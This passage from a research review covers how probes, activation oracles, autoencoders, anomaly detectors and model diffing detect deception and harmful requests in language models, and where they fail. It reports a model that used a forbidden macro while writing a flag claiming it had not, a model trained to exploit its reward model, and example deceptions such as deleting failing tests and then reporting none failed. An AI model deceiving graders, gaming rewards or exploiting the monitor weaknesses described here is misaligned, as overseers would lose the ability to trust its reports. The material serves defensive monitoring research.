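This seems the most promising explanation, but the evidence for it is indirect. When Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on false answers to politically sensitive questions, adding a follow-up question improved every probe in the larger Qwen models. However, the lies in Goyal's study were also statements the model had reason to believe were false, and the probes still transferred poorly. Those probes read the original reply without a follow-up question, so the follow-up may be important.

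A direct test would apply a probe trained on the 28 families to Natarajan's ten datasets, with and without a follow-up question. Five of those datasets come from the MASK benchmark, which also supplied some of the probe's training conversations, so at most the other five would be new to the probe.

### Harmful requests from new categories

Detectors of harmful requests have a similar problem, and researchers have identified some of the surface cues behind it. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the activations of seven open models. The classifiers were at least 98.8% accurate on new examples from the collections used in training, but they caught between 0% and 43.4% of the harmful requests in two other collections, HarmBench and AdvBench.

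Wang and colleagues tested what the classifiers had learned by replacing the harmful content of requests while keeping the form of the sentence. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers still labelled 63–92% of these harmless requests as harmful, but they labelled most of them correctly after the researchers reworded them. They also flagged 40–80% of harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

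The training data made such mistakes likely. The harmless examples were ordinary instructions, while one of the two harmful collections, ForbiddenQuestions, consisted of questions, judging by its name. A classifier could have done well on this training data by telling questions from instructions, but it would then have missed most of AdvBench, which consists of harmful instructions. Classifiers trained on ForbiddenQuestions caught at most 15.2% of AdvBench.

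When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a request was harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. The researchers conclude that the classifiers are at fault. That is probably correct, but a direct question also prompts the model to work out the answer. When the model only reads a request, its activations might not contain the answer in the same form.

Other probes have transferred almost perfectly between the same kinds of collections. In *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026), a linear probe trained on JailbreakBench caught all 520 requests in AdvBench and all but 2 of the 400 in HarmBench. Most requests in JailbreakBench and AdvBench use direct verbs such as "make" and "create", so a shared style may have helped. But the probe also did well on HarmBench's copyright requests, which lack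 those verbs, so style can't be the whole explanation.

Leaving out one category of harm at a time is a better test of novelty. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (September 2026) did this while transferring a probe between models. It trained the probe on Llama's activations and fitted a rotation to align them with those of Falcon-Mamba, which has a different design. Neither the probe nor the rotation used the left-out category. On a dataset with 14 categories of harm, the transferred probe reached an AUROC of 1.00 on the left-out category, compared with 0.51 for a control that paired the two models' activations at random.

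This suggests that both models represent a new category of harm much as they represent the others, and that the pattern is similar in the two models. But a perfect score may mean the test was easy. If harmful requests in all 14 categories share a style that the harmless requests lack, a detector could learn that style from 13 categories and use it to recognize the one left out.

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, September 2026) tested whether methods for preventing harmful answers, rather than detectors, transfer between cybercrime, physical harm and toxicity. Fine-tuning on one category often helped with the others. Pushing activations along a probe's direction had little effect, often even in the category the probe came from. A direction that separates harmful from harmless text may therefore not be one the model uses to determine how it answers.

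Guan and colleagues trained detectors on a mixture of harms, then tested them on answers that a model gave under attempts to bypass its safeguards. Four kinds of probe scored between 0.965 and 0.982, and two text monitors scored 0.995 and 0.996. The researchers set thresholds intended to flag 5% of safe answers, but the probes wrongly flagged 10–19% of new safe answers. One likely reason is that the researchers had only 51 safe answers for setting the thresholds.

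The hardest tests compare harmful requests with harmless ones that look similar. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes on XSTest, a collection in which safe requests contain alarming words. On XSTest, probes from four model families scored between 0.878 and 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best classifier that used only the words, so the activations add information beyond the vocabulary. On a collection by other authors, the probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the word-based classifier. At their default threshold, the probes flagged roughly a third of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

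*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested probes on 70 harmful requests, each paired with a closely matched harmless one. Probes that had separated harmful from harmless requests well in broad collections were much worse at ranking these. A harmful request could score above its own partner but below the harmless request from another pair, so choosing a new threshold didn't remove the errors.

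## Reading activations without labelled examples of the concept

The detectors described so far were trained on texts labelled as deceptive or harmful, but nobody has examples of a scheme that no model has tried. A developer who can imagine the scheme could describe it in words and build a detector from the description. Someone with no scheme in mind could ask a model that reads activations what they contain, or flag every activation that looks unfamiliar. The first two methods rely on words, so they may work better for concepts made of nameable parts than for stored units that have no name.

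### Building a detector from a description

Researchers steer a model by adding a vector to its activations while it writes, which changes its output. In *HYPERSTEER*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to produce such vectors from descriptions, such as a request to use C++ syntax. This network is a copy of the steered model without its later layers. It learned to produce vectors that made the steered model write what each description called for. The training set had about 16,000 descriptions, taken from the labels of sparse autoencoder latents.

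The researchers then tried 500 descriptions that the network had not been trained on. A language model gave each output three scores from 0 to 2, for following the user's request, matching the description and reading fluently. The table shows the harmonic mean of the three scores.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| HyperSteer with access to the model's activations | 0.608 | 0.934 |
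| HyperSteer with the description only | 0.373 | 0.633 |
| No steering, description added to the prompt | 0.762 | 1.091 |

The best earlier steering method, which has to learn a separate vector for each description, scored 0.509 and 0.630 on 500 descriptions it had trained on. So HyperSteer must have learned something general about how descriptions correspond to directions.

However, a vector that steers a model towards a concept may not be useful for detecting that concept. For example, a vector may push a model towards writing C++ even if ordinary C++ code doesn't shift the activations along it. The better version of HyperSteer also computes a different vector for each prompt, so it doesn't supply one fixed direction that a probe could use. Sun and colleagues add that their method needs data with much more complex concepts. A deception with several parts would be such a concept.

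*Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) tested concept detection directly. For each of ten concepts, such as references to JSON (a data format), an AI agent wrote 25 closely matched sentences with and without the concept. It ran them through Gemma-2-9B and used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a probe. The probes' mean AUROC was 0.892, or 0.856 against near misses only, such as code that handles data but never mentions JSON. Sparse autoencoder latents scored 0.704 and 0.693 respectively, even though the benchmark defined each concept from its latent's label. The near-miss scores are rough because each concept had only two to eight near misses.

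This method measures whatever the example sentences have in common inside the model, and doesn't assume that the direction for a concept is the sum of the directions for its parts. What the sentences have in common could include a stored unit, but only if they activate it. If a coding model has learned to invent test logs, its unit for the trick may be active when it invents one but not when it reads about someone else doing so. Balasubramanian and Feizi also point out that their agent can't express a conjunction that no single direction isolates.

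HyperSteer relies more on nameable parts. It predicts the vector for a new description by generalizing from the descriptions it was trained on. If a model happened to assign an arbitrary direction to a behaviour, a description such as "invents a passing test log" would not be enough to predict that direction.

### Asking a model to read activations

An activation reader is a language model that has learned to put activations into words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made one kind by fine-tuning a copy of the model they wanted to read. The copy, called an oracle, receives a question that contains a placeholder token. After the second layer, the researchers take the activation $v$ that they want to read, rescale it, and add it to the placeholder's own activation $h$:

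$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The oracle then answers as if the activation were part of its prompt. It was trained on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about instructions the original model had received, answering yes-or-no questions about a text (such as whether a review is positive), and predicting the words just before or after the activation. The training examples need correct answers, but none of those answers has to concern the concept that someone later asks about.

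Oracles can report facts that don't appear in the text. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people. They then gave each model only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle for the person's favourite food or board game. These facts are arbitrary, so a model can't compute them from the parts of the name and has to store them. The oracles answered about 14% of the questions correctly for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, although they had never been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. An untrained copy of the open models answered about 5% correctly. Oracles can therefore read some stored facts but miss most, perhaps partly because the models encoded the facts weakly.

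These methods do better when the hidden information is a familiar concept. In another test, 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B had each learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The model already had a representation of the moon before it learned to keep the word secret. Balasubramanian and Feizi counted closely related guesses as correct and found that an oracle succeeded 80% of the time. Their agent reached 73% after a single search of a database of ordinary text for similar activations.

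An oracle also needs someone to think of the right question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two copies of a model together. The verbalizer writes a short explanation $z$ of an activation $h$. The reconstructor, written AR below, sees only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation. Both start by learning from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for explanations that keep the error small:

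$$\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2.$$

The finished pairs recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations. No step requires a labelled example of any concept.

The explanations can describe a new deception in terms of familiar concepts. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a programming task without macros. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True". The explanations described an attempt to mislead the grader, although the model's text never mentioned one.

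Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward model, the program that scores answers during training. The model had learned about the flaws from made-up documents about a fictional Oxford study. The autoencoder was trained only on generic text, yet its explanations sometimes named the study, and an AI agent using them could find the root cause of the model's behaviour. With a sparse autoencoder trained on generic text, the agent found latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea that connects them.

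This is encouraging, because the verbalizer named a concept absent from its own training text. But it started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it may have recalled the study from its own weights instead of reading it from the activation. The choice of layer also mattered, since autoencoders trained on a later layer often mentioned individual habits but never reward models. The concept also already had a name in the documents, while a trick that a model discovers by trial and error would not have one.

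### Invented details and blind spots

Explanations from activation readers often contain made-up claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a royal chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more often true than claims about details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. They recommend reading explanations for themes and checking any important conclusion by another method.

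Oracles have the same problem, and their training doesn't teach them to express uncertainty. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved the training data and other parts of the method but report that the oracles still frequently invent details. Asking repeatedly helps filter out wrong answers. In the secret-word game, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers drew ten answers and accepted one only if at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the accepted answers were right, but only 19.4% of cases produced an accepted answer. A monitor that used this rule would raise few false alarms but would give no answer most of the time.

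A reader can also learn to ignore a concept. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, then trained a new oracle on each copy's activations. One might expect an oracle to become an expert on the model it trained on. For copies that gave hints and had trained only on the word game, the opposite happened:

| Oracle trained on activations from | Secret word named exactly |
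|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71% |
| A copy hiding the same word | 35% |

A linear probe could still find the word inside the oracle, so the information had reached it. Removing training's changes to the oracle's middle layers raised the probability it gave to the word, but only partly fixed the failure. One plausible explanation is that the hidden word was present in all the training activations but was never the answer to a question, so the oracle learned to treat it as background. The differences were smaller for copies trained to refuse all requests for the word, which were harder for every oracle to read.

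A company could create this blind spot by training an activation reader on the model it suspects, but this doesn't always happen. The autoencoder for the misaligned Haiku model was also trained on that model's activations, and its output still named the hidden concept.

### Telling true accounts from near misses

A vague explanation could still be useful if it let a monitor choose between a true account of what happened and a false one. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured this with publicly released autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B (96 real conversations) and Gemma-3-12B (93).

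For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account of each of four aspects: the topic, the kind of exchange, what the user did and what the assistant did. It then edited each true account to make two sets of up to eight false ones, changing one claim per account in the first set and two in the second. For example, a reality-shifting adventure might become a time-travelling one. For each set, another language model, the judge, read the explanation of one activation from near the end of the conversation and chose which of the true and false accounts fitted it best.

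Some false accounts are easy to reject without any evidence, so Denamganaï also gave the judge the explanation of a different conversation and used the result as a floor. The gain is the share of the distance from this floor to a perfect score that the right explanation covers:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}.$$

The score is the share of false accounts that the judge ranks below the true one. With Qwen's explanations, the score was 0.615 and the floor was 0.563, a gain of 0.052 out of a possible 0.437, or 12%.

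| What the judge read | Gain with the original true account | Gain with the true account reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of Qwen's activation | 12% | 12.5% |
| Explanation of Gemma's activation | 26% | 25% |
| The conversation itself | 99.7% | 91.8% |

The explanations conveyed what each conversation was about. When the false accounts were true accounts of other conversations, the judge reading Qwen's explanations scored 0.857, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. But the explanations rarely conveyed the details that distinguish a true account from a false one that differs in a single claim. That is a serious weakness for a monitor, because "the agent sent the label" and "the agent sent a forged label" also differ in only one claim.

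Other methods of reading activations did no better. The judge gained 19% from an activation oracle's answers for Gemma, and at most 7% from the logit lens, which lists the words that an activation would make most likely if the model stopped at that layer. The oracle result probably understates what oracles can do, because Denamganaï gave it only the general request "Describe this text" and used a layer it was not trained on.

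The activation may be part of the problem. A linear probe that predicted a summary vector of the conversation from Qwen's activation gained 17% with the original accounts and an insignificant 5% with the reworded ones. A single activation near the end of a conversation may not hold much accessible detail. The test also did not follow the advice to look for themes that recur across many tokens.

Denamganaï argues that the training objective is another cause, since it never asks an explanation to rule out a similar but false account. A good reconstruction doesn't even require the words to have their usual meanings. Suppose the verbalizer, AV, swaps "trademark" and "copyright" in every explanation, and the reconstructor swaps them back before rebuilding the activation. If $\sigma$ is the swap, then

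$$(\mathrm{AR} \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ \mathrm{AV}) = \mathrm{AR} \circ \mathrm{AV}.$$

The rebuilt activations are identical, so the reconstruction score is too, but anyone who reads the explanations will believe the wrong account.

Training can end in a similar state. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a pair that started from entirely implausible statements eventually reconstructed Qwen's activations almost as well as a normal pair, though 99.3% of its statements were still implausible. But a private code of this kind doesn't seem to explain the near-miss results. Denamganaï compared accounts with explanations by passing both through a reconstructor. For Qwen, a reconstructor from the other model's pair did about as well as the one that had trained with the verbalizer. Gemma's own reconstructor did better with the original accounts, but it too failed to separate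 most true accounts from near misses.

### Whether a hint caused the answer

Anyone could answer every question in that test by reading the conversation, without an activation reader. These tools would be more valuable for facts about the model's processing that the text doesn't reveal. Denamganaï tested one such fact with multiple-choice questions that the models answered with a single letter. Each question came with a hint, such as a professor's opinion or an answer key obtained through unauthorized access.

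Some hints changed the model's answer, while others pointed to the answer it would have given anyway. Both kinds of transcript show a hint for a letter followed by that letter, so only a separate run without the hint can distinguish them. The hints that changed an answer all pointed to wrong options, so a judge that knew the right answers could use them to guess which hints had mattered. Denamganaï therefore also scored the judges on sets of questions where every hint was wrong.

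A linear probe trained on labelled cases could detect from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer. On two question sets, its AUROC was 0.73 and 0.72 for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma. Yet none of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. No monitor improved by more than 8% when given the explanations, and the language-model judge did not improve at all with those for Qwen.

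A weighted sum of the activations, fitted to labelled examples, could therefore recover the information, but the explanations left it out. "The hint changed the answer" is easy to put into words, so a lack of nameable parts can't explain the omission. These results cover one task and one token position, and an explanation of another token might have included the hint. Still, when a reader's explanations don't include a deception, that is only weak evidence that the model isn't deceiving anyone.

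### Flagging unfamiliar activations

Anomaly detection needs neither labels nor words. It compares each new activation with a large reference set and raises an alarm if the new one is too different. A common measure of the difference is the Mahalanobis distance $D$:

$$D^2 = (h - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average reference activation and $\Sigma$ measures how much these activations vary in each direction. A shift counts more in directions where the reference activations vary little.

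A new combination of familiar parts may barely raise this measure. In the earlier toy model, a false claim adds 1 to the first number of the activation and a forged file adds 1 to the second. Suppose 10% of the reference activations contain a false claim, another 10% contain a forged file, and none contains both. These two numbers contribute 0.25 to $D^2$ for an activation with neither part, 9 for one with either part alone, and 20.25 for one with both.

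The combination would stand out if the activation had only these two numbers. But suppose it has 3,998 others that vary independently, with a normal distribution. They add about 3,998 to $D^2$, with a standard deviation of about 89, which is much larger than the extra 20. $D^2$ would then detect the combination with an AUROC of about 0.56.

A stored unit could be much easier to notice. Suppose the model represents the whole trick by adding 1 in a direction where the reference activations have a standard deviation of 0.05. This adds $1/0.05^2 = 400$ to $D^2$, which puts it more than four standard deviations above normal. A stored unit in a direction that ordinary text uses heavily would not stand out like this.

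Reconstruction-based detectors learn to compress and rebuild the reference activations, then flag any activation they rebuild badly. A dictionary with one latent for false claims and one for forged files rebuilds their sum, (1, 1, 0), without error. It can't rebuild any of a stored unit at (0, 0, 1), so the squared error is 1. For the partly stored concept at (0.5, 0.5, 0.7), the squared error is 0.7², or 0.49, all from the third component, which neither latent can represent.

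In these toy cases, anomaly detectors work well where probes for the parts work poorly, and vice versa, so an operator might use both. Reconstructions of real activations are much less exact. The natural language autoencoders left 20–40% of the variation unexplained, and a detector would have to distinguish a new component from that unexplained variation. A detector will also fail to flag a stored trick if the trick is common in the reference data, which could happen if a company collects the data after the training that taught the model the trick.

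Unfamiliar activations are usually harmless. Balasubramanian and Feizi's first database contained so few legal documents that it had no close match for the subject of a congressional bill. An anomaly detector using it as a reference might have flagged ordinary legislation.

An operator could instead look for pairs of features that have never occurred together, which would catch the forged file and the false report. But 10,000 features form about 50 million pairs, and most of the pairs missing from any reference set would be harmless, such as a feature for tax returns paired with one for penguins.

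## Testing a monitor on unseen concepts and finding newly stored ones

Researchers can't test a monitor on a scheme nobody has thought of, but they can withhold known deceptions from its training in ways that imitate each kind of novelty. Computational linguists already run similar tests on programs that inflect words, for example by turning "see" plus "past tense" into "saw". Kodner, Payne and colleagues (2023), in *Morphological Inflection*, sorted test items by whether the word and the grammatical category had each occurred in training. Across six languages and four programs, accuracy with small training sets was 80% for familiar categories and 31% for unfamiliar ones. Choosing test items at random would have hidden much of this difference, because about 80% of randomly chosen items had a familiar category.

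### A grid of deceptions

A similar test for deception could use a grid with three ways to mislead someone and four settings. This grid is a proposal, not an established standard. The settings might be refunds, software testing, travel bookings and financial reports. In software testing, an agent could mislead the user with:

- *A false statement*: it says that all the tests passed, although two failed.
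- *An omission*: it reports the tests that passed and doesn't mention that it skipped the slow ones.
- *A misleading truth*: it deletes the failing tests and then truthfully reports that none failed.

Each of the twelve cells needs many scenarios, and each scenario needs an honest version that matches the deceptive one in length, wording and subject.

Researchers would first train a detector on eleven of the twelve cells and test it on the remaining one, holding out each cell in turn. The way of misleading and the setting would both appear in the training data, and only their combination would be new. Next, they would withhold a whole column, such as software testing, or a whole row, such as omission, so that the setting or the way of misleading is also new.

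These cells are new only to the detector, since the model has probably read about each of them. The last step therefore teaches the model something new. Researchers could train it on documents about a fictional company where "plorving" a report means removing the failed checks before a client sees it. They would train a second copy on the same documents, except that plorving means correcting the spelling. Both copies then read the same transcript, in which an agent plorves a report and tells the client that it is ready. Nothing in the word itself reveals its meaning, so any difference in the detector's scores must come from what each copy has learned.

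Even a model that represents concepts productively has to memorize what an invented word means, but it could link the word to features it already has. Similarly, English speakers have to memorize that "kick the bucket" means "die", without needing a second concept of dying. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts for recall, the share of deceptive cases that the detector catches.

| New to the detector | If the concept is productive | If the concept is stored |
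|---|---|---|
| One cell | Recall is close to that in the other cells | Recall is close to the false positive rate |
| A column (one setting) | Recall falls only a little, because the ways to mislead are familiar | Recall is close to the false positive rate |
| A row (one way to mislead) | Recall falls, but the detector responds to whatever the row shares with other deceptions | Recall is close to the false positive rate |
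| The invented concept | The detector flags the transcript only in the copy that learned the deceptive meaning | The detector flags it in neither copy |

A partly stored concept would give intermediate results, as would stored units whose directions happen to be similar. Low recall can also come from a limitation of the detector. Researchers should therefore train a second detector on all twelve cells and compare the two on the withheld cell. If both have low recall there, the cell is hard for this type of detector, and the low recall is not evidence of storage.

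The documents describe plorving in familiar terms, so it is probably easier to detect than a trick a model discovers through rewards. A detector that passes the last step could still miss such a trick.

### What a good score proves

A detector that catches every deception in eleven cells and 40% in the twelfth has an average recall of (11 × 100% + 40%)/12 = 95%. An operator who saw only the average wouldn't know that the detector misses 60% of one kind of deception.

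Researchers should therefore report each cell separately, although the worst result may be due to chance. If the true recall is 95% in all twelve cells and each cell has 60 deceptive cases, there is a 63% chance that at least one cell will show a recall of 90% or less. Retesting the worst cell on new cases would show whether the weakness is real.

A perfect score also proves less than it seems to. If a detector misses a share $p$ of all cases, the chance that it misses none of $n$ independent cases is

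$$(1-p)^n.$$

With 60 cases, this chance is 5% when $p$ is 4.9%, so catching all 60 shows with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 5%. To lower that limit to 1%, the detector would have to catch 299 cases out of 299, and for 0.1%, 2,995 out of 2,995. For 95% confidence in all twelve cells at once, the limit for each cell rises to 8.7%, even if the detector catches all 60 cases in every cell.

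The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. If a language model produced the 60 transcripts by rewording six scenarios, and the detector treats all versions of a scenario alike, there are effectively only six cases and the limit is 39%. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms, so a detector that flags none of 60 honest cases could still have a false positive rate of almost 5%. Testing more cases from the grid does not give a limit for kinds of deception outside it.

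### Leakage between training and test data

Scores can also be too high because of leakage, where the test data shares something with the training data that future cases won't. For example, a program that has seen the Spanish verb form "pongo" in training can more easily produce "ponga" in a test.

One comparison of inflection programs found that accuracy fell by 30 percentage points when none of the test words had occurred in training in any form. Payne and Kodner (2025) found a smaller drop in *Lemmas Matter, But Not Like That*. They tested each program on equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar words, using the same training set for both. Across 36 languages, accuracy averaged 92% for familiar words and 81% for unfamiliar ones, a drop of 11 points.

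The earlier comparison used two training sets, and the one for testing unfamiliar words contained about 29% fewer distinct words. Programs handle unfamiliar words better after training on more distinct words, so this difference made the drop larger. Payne and Kodner estimate that it added about 2.5 points to the drop on average in the three language families they re-examined. The earlier comparison also included many languages with very few training words, where unfamiliar words cause the most trouble.

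Deception datasets can leak in the same way. Suppose most of the deceptive transcripts are about a lost parcel and most of the honest ones are about a late train. If researchers randomly split them between training and testing, a detector can score well by recognizing the parcel. Style can also leak if one language model writes all the deceptive transcripts in a similar tone. Researchers can reduce these problems by assigning scenarios to training or testing before anyone writes the transcripts, using an honest and a deceptive version of each scenario, and having different models or people write the test set.

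Withholding a row of the grid removes a third of the training data, so recall might fall only because the detector had less to learn from, as in the earlier comparison. The comparison detector, which trains on all twelve cells, should therefore use the same total number of transcripts and scenarios as the detector that trains on eight.

### Comparing a model before and after training

A company that has trained a model further can also look for newly stored units directly, by running the same texts through the old and new versions and subtracting the old activations from the new ones. In a toy model, the activation for an invented test log might be (0.9, 0.4, 0) before training and (0.2, 0.1, 0.8) afterwards. A probe for false claims with the weights (1, 0, 0) would score the log 0.9 before and 0.2 after, and would probably stop flagging it. The difference, (−0.7, −0.3, 0.8), shows that the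 familiar parts have weakened and something has appeared in a new direction.

Training changes activations for many reasons, so the comparison needs a control. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared models that had planted hidden behaviours with controls trained on the same prompts but with normal answers. Some apparent detections also occurred in the controls, so these reflected only the effects of fine-tuning. In the grid, the copy that learned the harmless meaning of "plorving" serves as this control.

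In a real model, researchers often use a crosscoder to find the new direction. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for both versions of the model. Each latent has a single strength $f_j$ for a given text but two directions, one for each version:

$$\hat{h}^{\text{old}} = b^{\text{old}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{old}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{new}} = b^{\text{new}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{new}}.$$

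If $d_j^{\text{old}}$ is zero and $d_j^{\text{new}}$ is not, the latent seems to represent something that only the new version has.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that latents that seem new after fine-tuning often represent concepts the base model already had. They compared Gemma 2 2B before and after chat tuning. A standard crosscoder assigned 3,176 latents to the chat model alone, but most of them also helped to explain the base model's activations. The sparsity penalty can shrink a latent's direction for the base model to zero when the concept is merely weaker there. The crosscoder can also use other latents to represent the same concept in the base model. A combination that the base model built from its parts could therefore look like a newly stored unit.

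A crosscoder that keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents largely avoided both problems. Its chatbot latents included one for false information from the user and several for different reasons to refuse a request. But Minder and colleagues could not tell whether a latent was new or had already existed and become active in different situations. A feature's direction can also rotate during fine-tuning, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends treating supposedly new features as hypotheses to test further.

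Crosscoders may also miss rare tricks, since a trick that appears in one text in a million might never get its own latent. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), latents for only one version of a model are active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many mix several meanings. A shared latent reduces the error for both versions, so a latent for only one has to be active more often to reduce the total error as much.

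### Do the differences survive realistic training?

Simpler comparisons have worked well on models with narrow fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models trained for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking. The researchers averaged the change in activations caused by fine-tuning over the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts. They translated this average into words and also added it to the model's activations to see how its writing changed. Given this information and five questions to ask each model, an AI agent identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the information did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

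These traces seem to be specific to narrow training, since ordinary chatbot training left few or none. When the researchers mixed the narrow training data with an equal amount of unrelated text, the agent could no longer reliably name even the general topic. They suspect that when all the training examples share a topic, the model overfits and its activations shift towards that topic on every text. But a stored trick might be active only when the model uses it, so an average over random web texts could miss it.

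*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that realistic training makes changes harder to find. The researchers used seven training methods to build 61 models with harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in any military context. Models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but how easily four interpretability methods could find it depended strongly on the training method. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had worked them into a model's ordinary training, and generally much harder to find when the model had learned them by imitating another model's answers.

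Activation readers have a similar limit. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, took the activation differences between original and modified models and gave them to autoencoders trained only on the original models. The explanations named the secret word for most of the 80 models that were hiding one. But the original models had already learned those words, so this is evidence that the method can detect an old unit in a new use, rather than a newly stored unit. The autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B was unusable on a version of the model trained on a further 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code.

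Comparing outputs is more robust than comparing activations in some cases. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) looked for tokens that fine-tuning had made more likely on ordinary text. These tokens revealed more about the training topic than activation differences did, even when unrelated text outnumbered the narrow data two to one. In models with planted biases, the method found words related to about a third of the biases. A language model can also read answers from both versions of a model and describe how they differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that this worked about as well as a method that uses sparse autoencoders. Both approaches can reveal a new behaviour, but not whether the model stores it as a unit.

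### What to do with each result

If recall in a withheld cell rises as researchers add other cells to the training data, the model's code is probably at least partly productive. In that case, the operator should add more varied families of deception to the training data. More examples of the same family are a poor substitute, since they slightly reduced Goyal and colleagues' scores on new types of lie. New families require labelled transcripts but no extra computation once the detector is running. But they can change the false positive rate. A detector trained on omissions might flag every short summary, so the operator has to reset the threshold using new honest cases.

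If recall rises only when the detector trains on the missing concept, the operator should add a dedicated detector. A linear probe on an activation with 4,000 numbers needs about 4,000 multiplications per token, which is negligible next to the roughly 70 billion that a 70-billion-parameter model performs. The main drawback is false alarms. Ten detectors that each flag 1% of harmless conversations will together flag 9.6% of them, if their errors are independent. To keep the total at 1%, each detector can flag only about 0.1% of harmless conversations, and at that setting it will catch fewer deceptions. The operator also needs labelled examples of the concept and must recheck the detector whenever the model trains further.

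If probes fail even after training on the concept, or nobody can supply examples, the operator has to *rely on a monitor that reads text*. A 7-billion-parameter monitor that reads everything a 70-billion-parameter model reads and writes adds roughly 10% to the computation. If it read only the 5% of conversations that a probe flags, it would add about 0.5%, and there would be fewer false alarms because both monitors would have to agree. But it would then never see the deceptions that the probe misses, which it was added to catch.

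A random sample of the remaining conversations helps to find tricks that a model uses often. If a trick occurs 1,000 times a month, a 2% sample will contain about 20 cases. Sampling is much less useful for a rare deception that does serious harm the first time, so the text monitor should read every conversation in which the model can take actions that could do such harm. Even then, the monitor can detect only what the text reveals, so it couldn't tell the deceptive meaning of "plorving" from the harmless one unless somebody explained the word.
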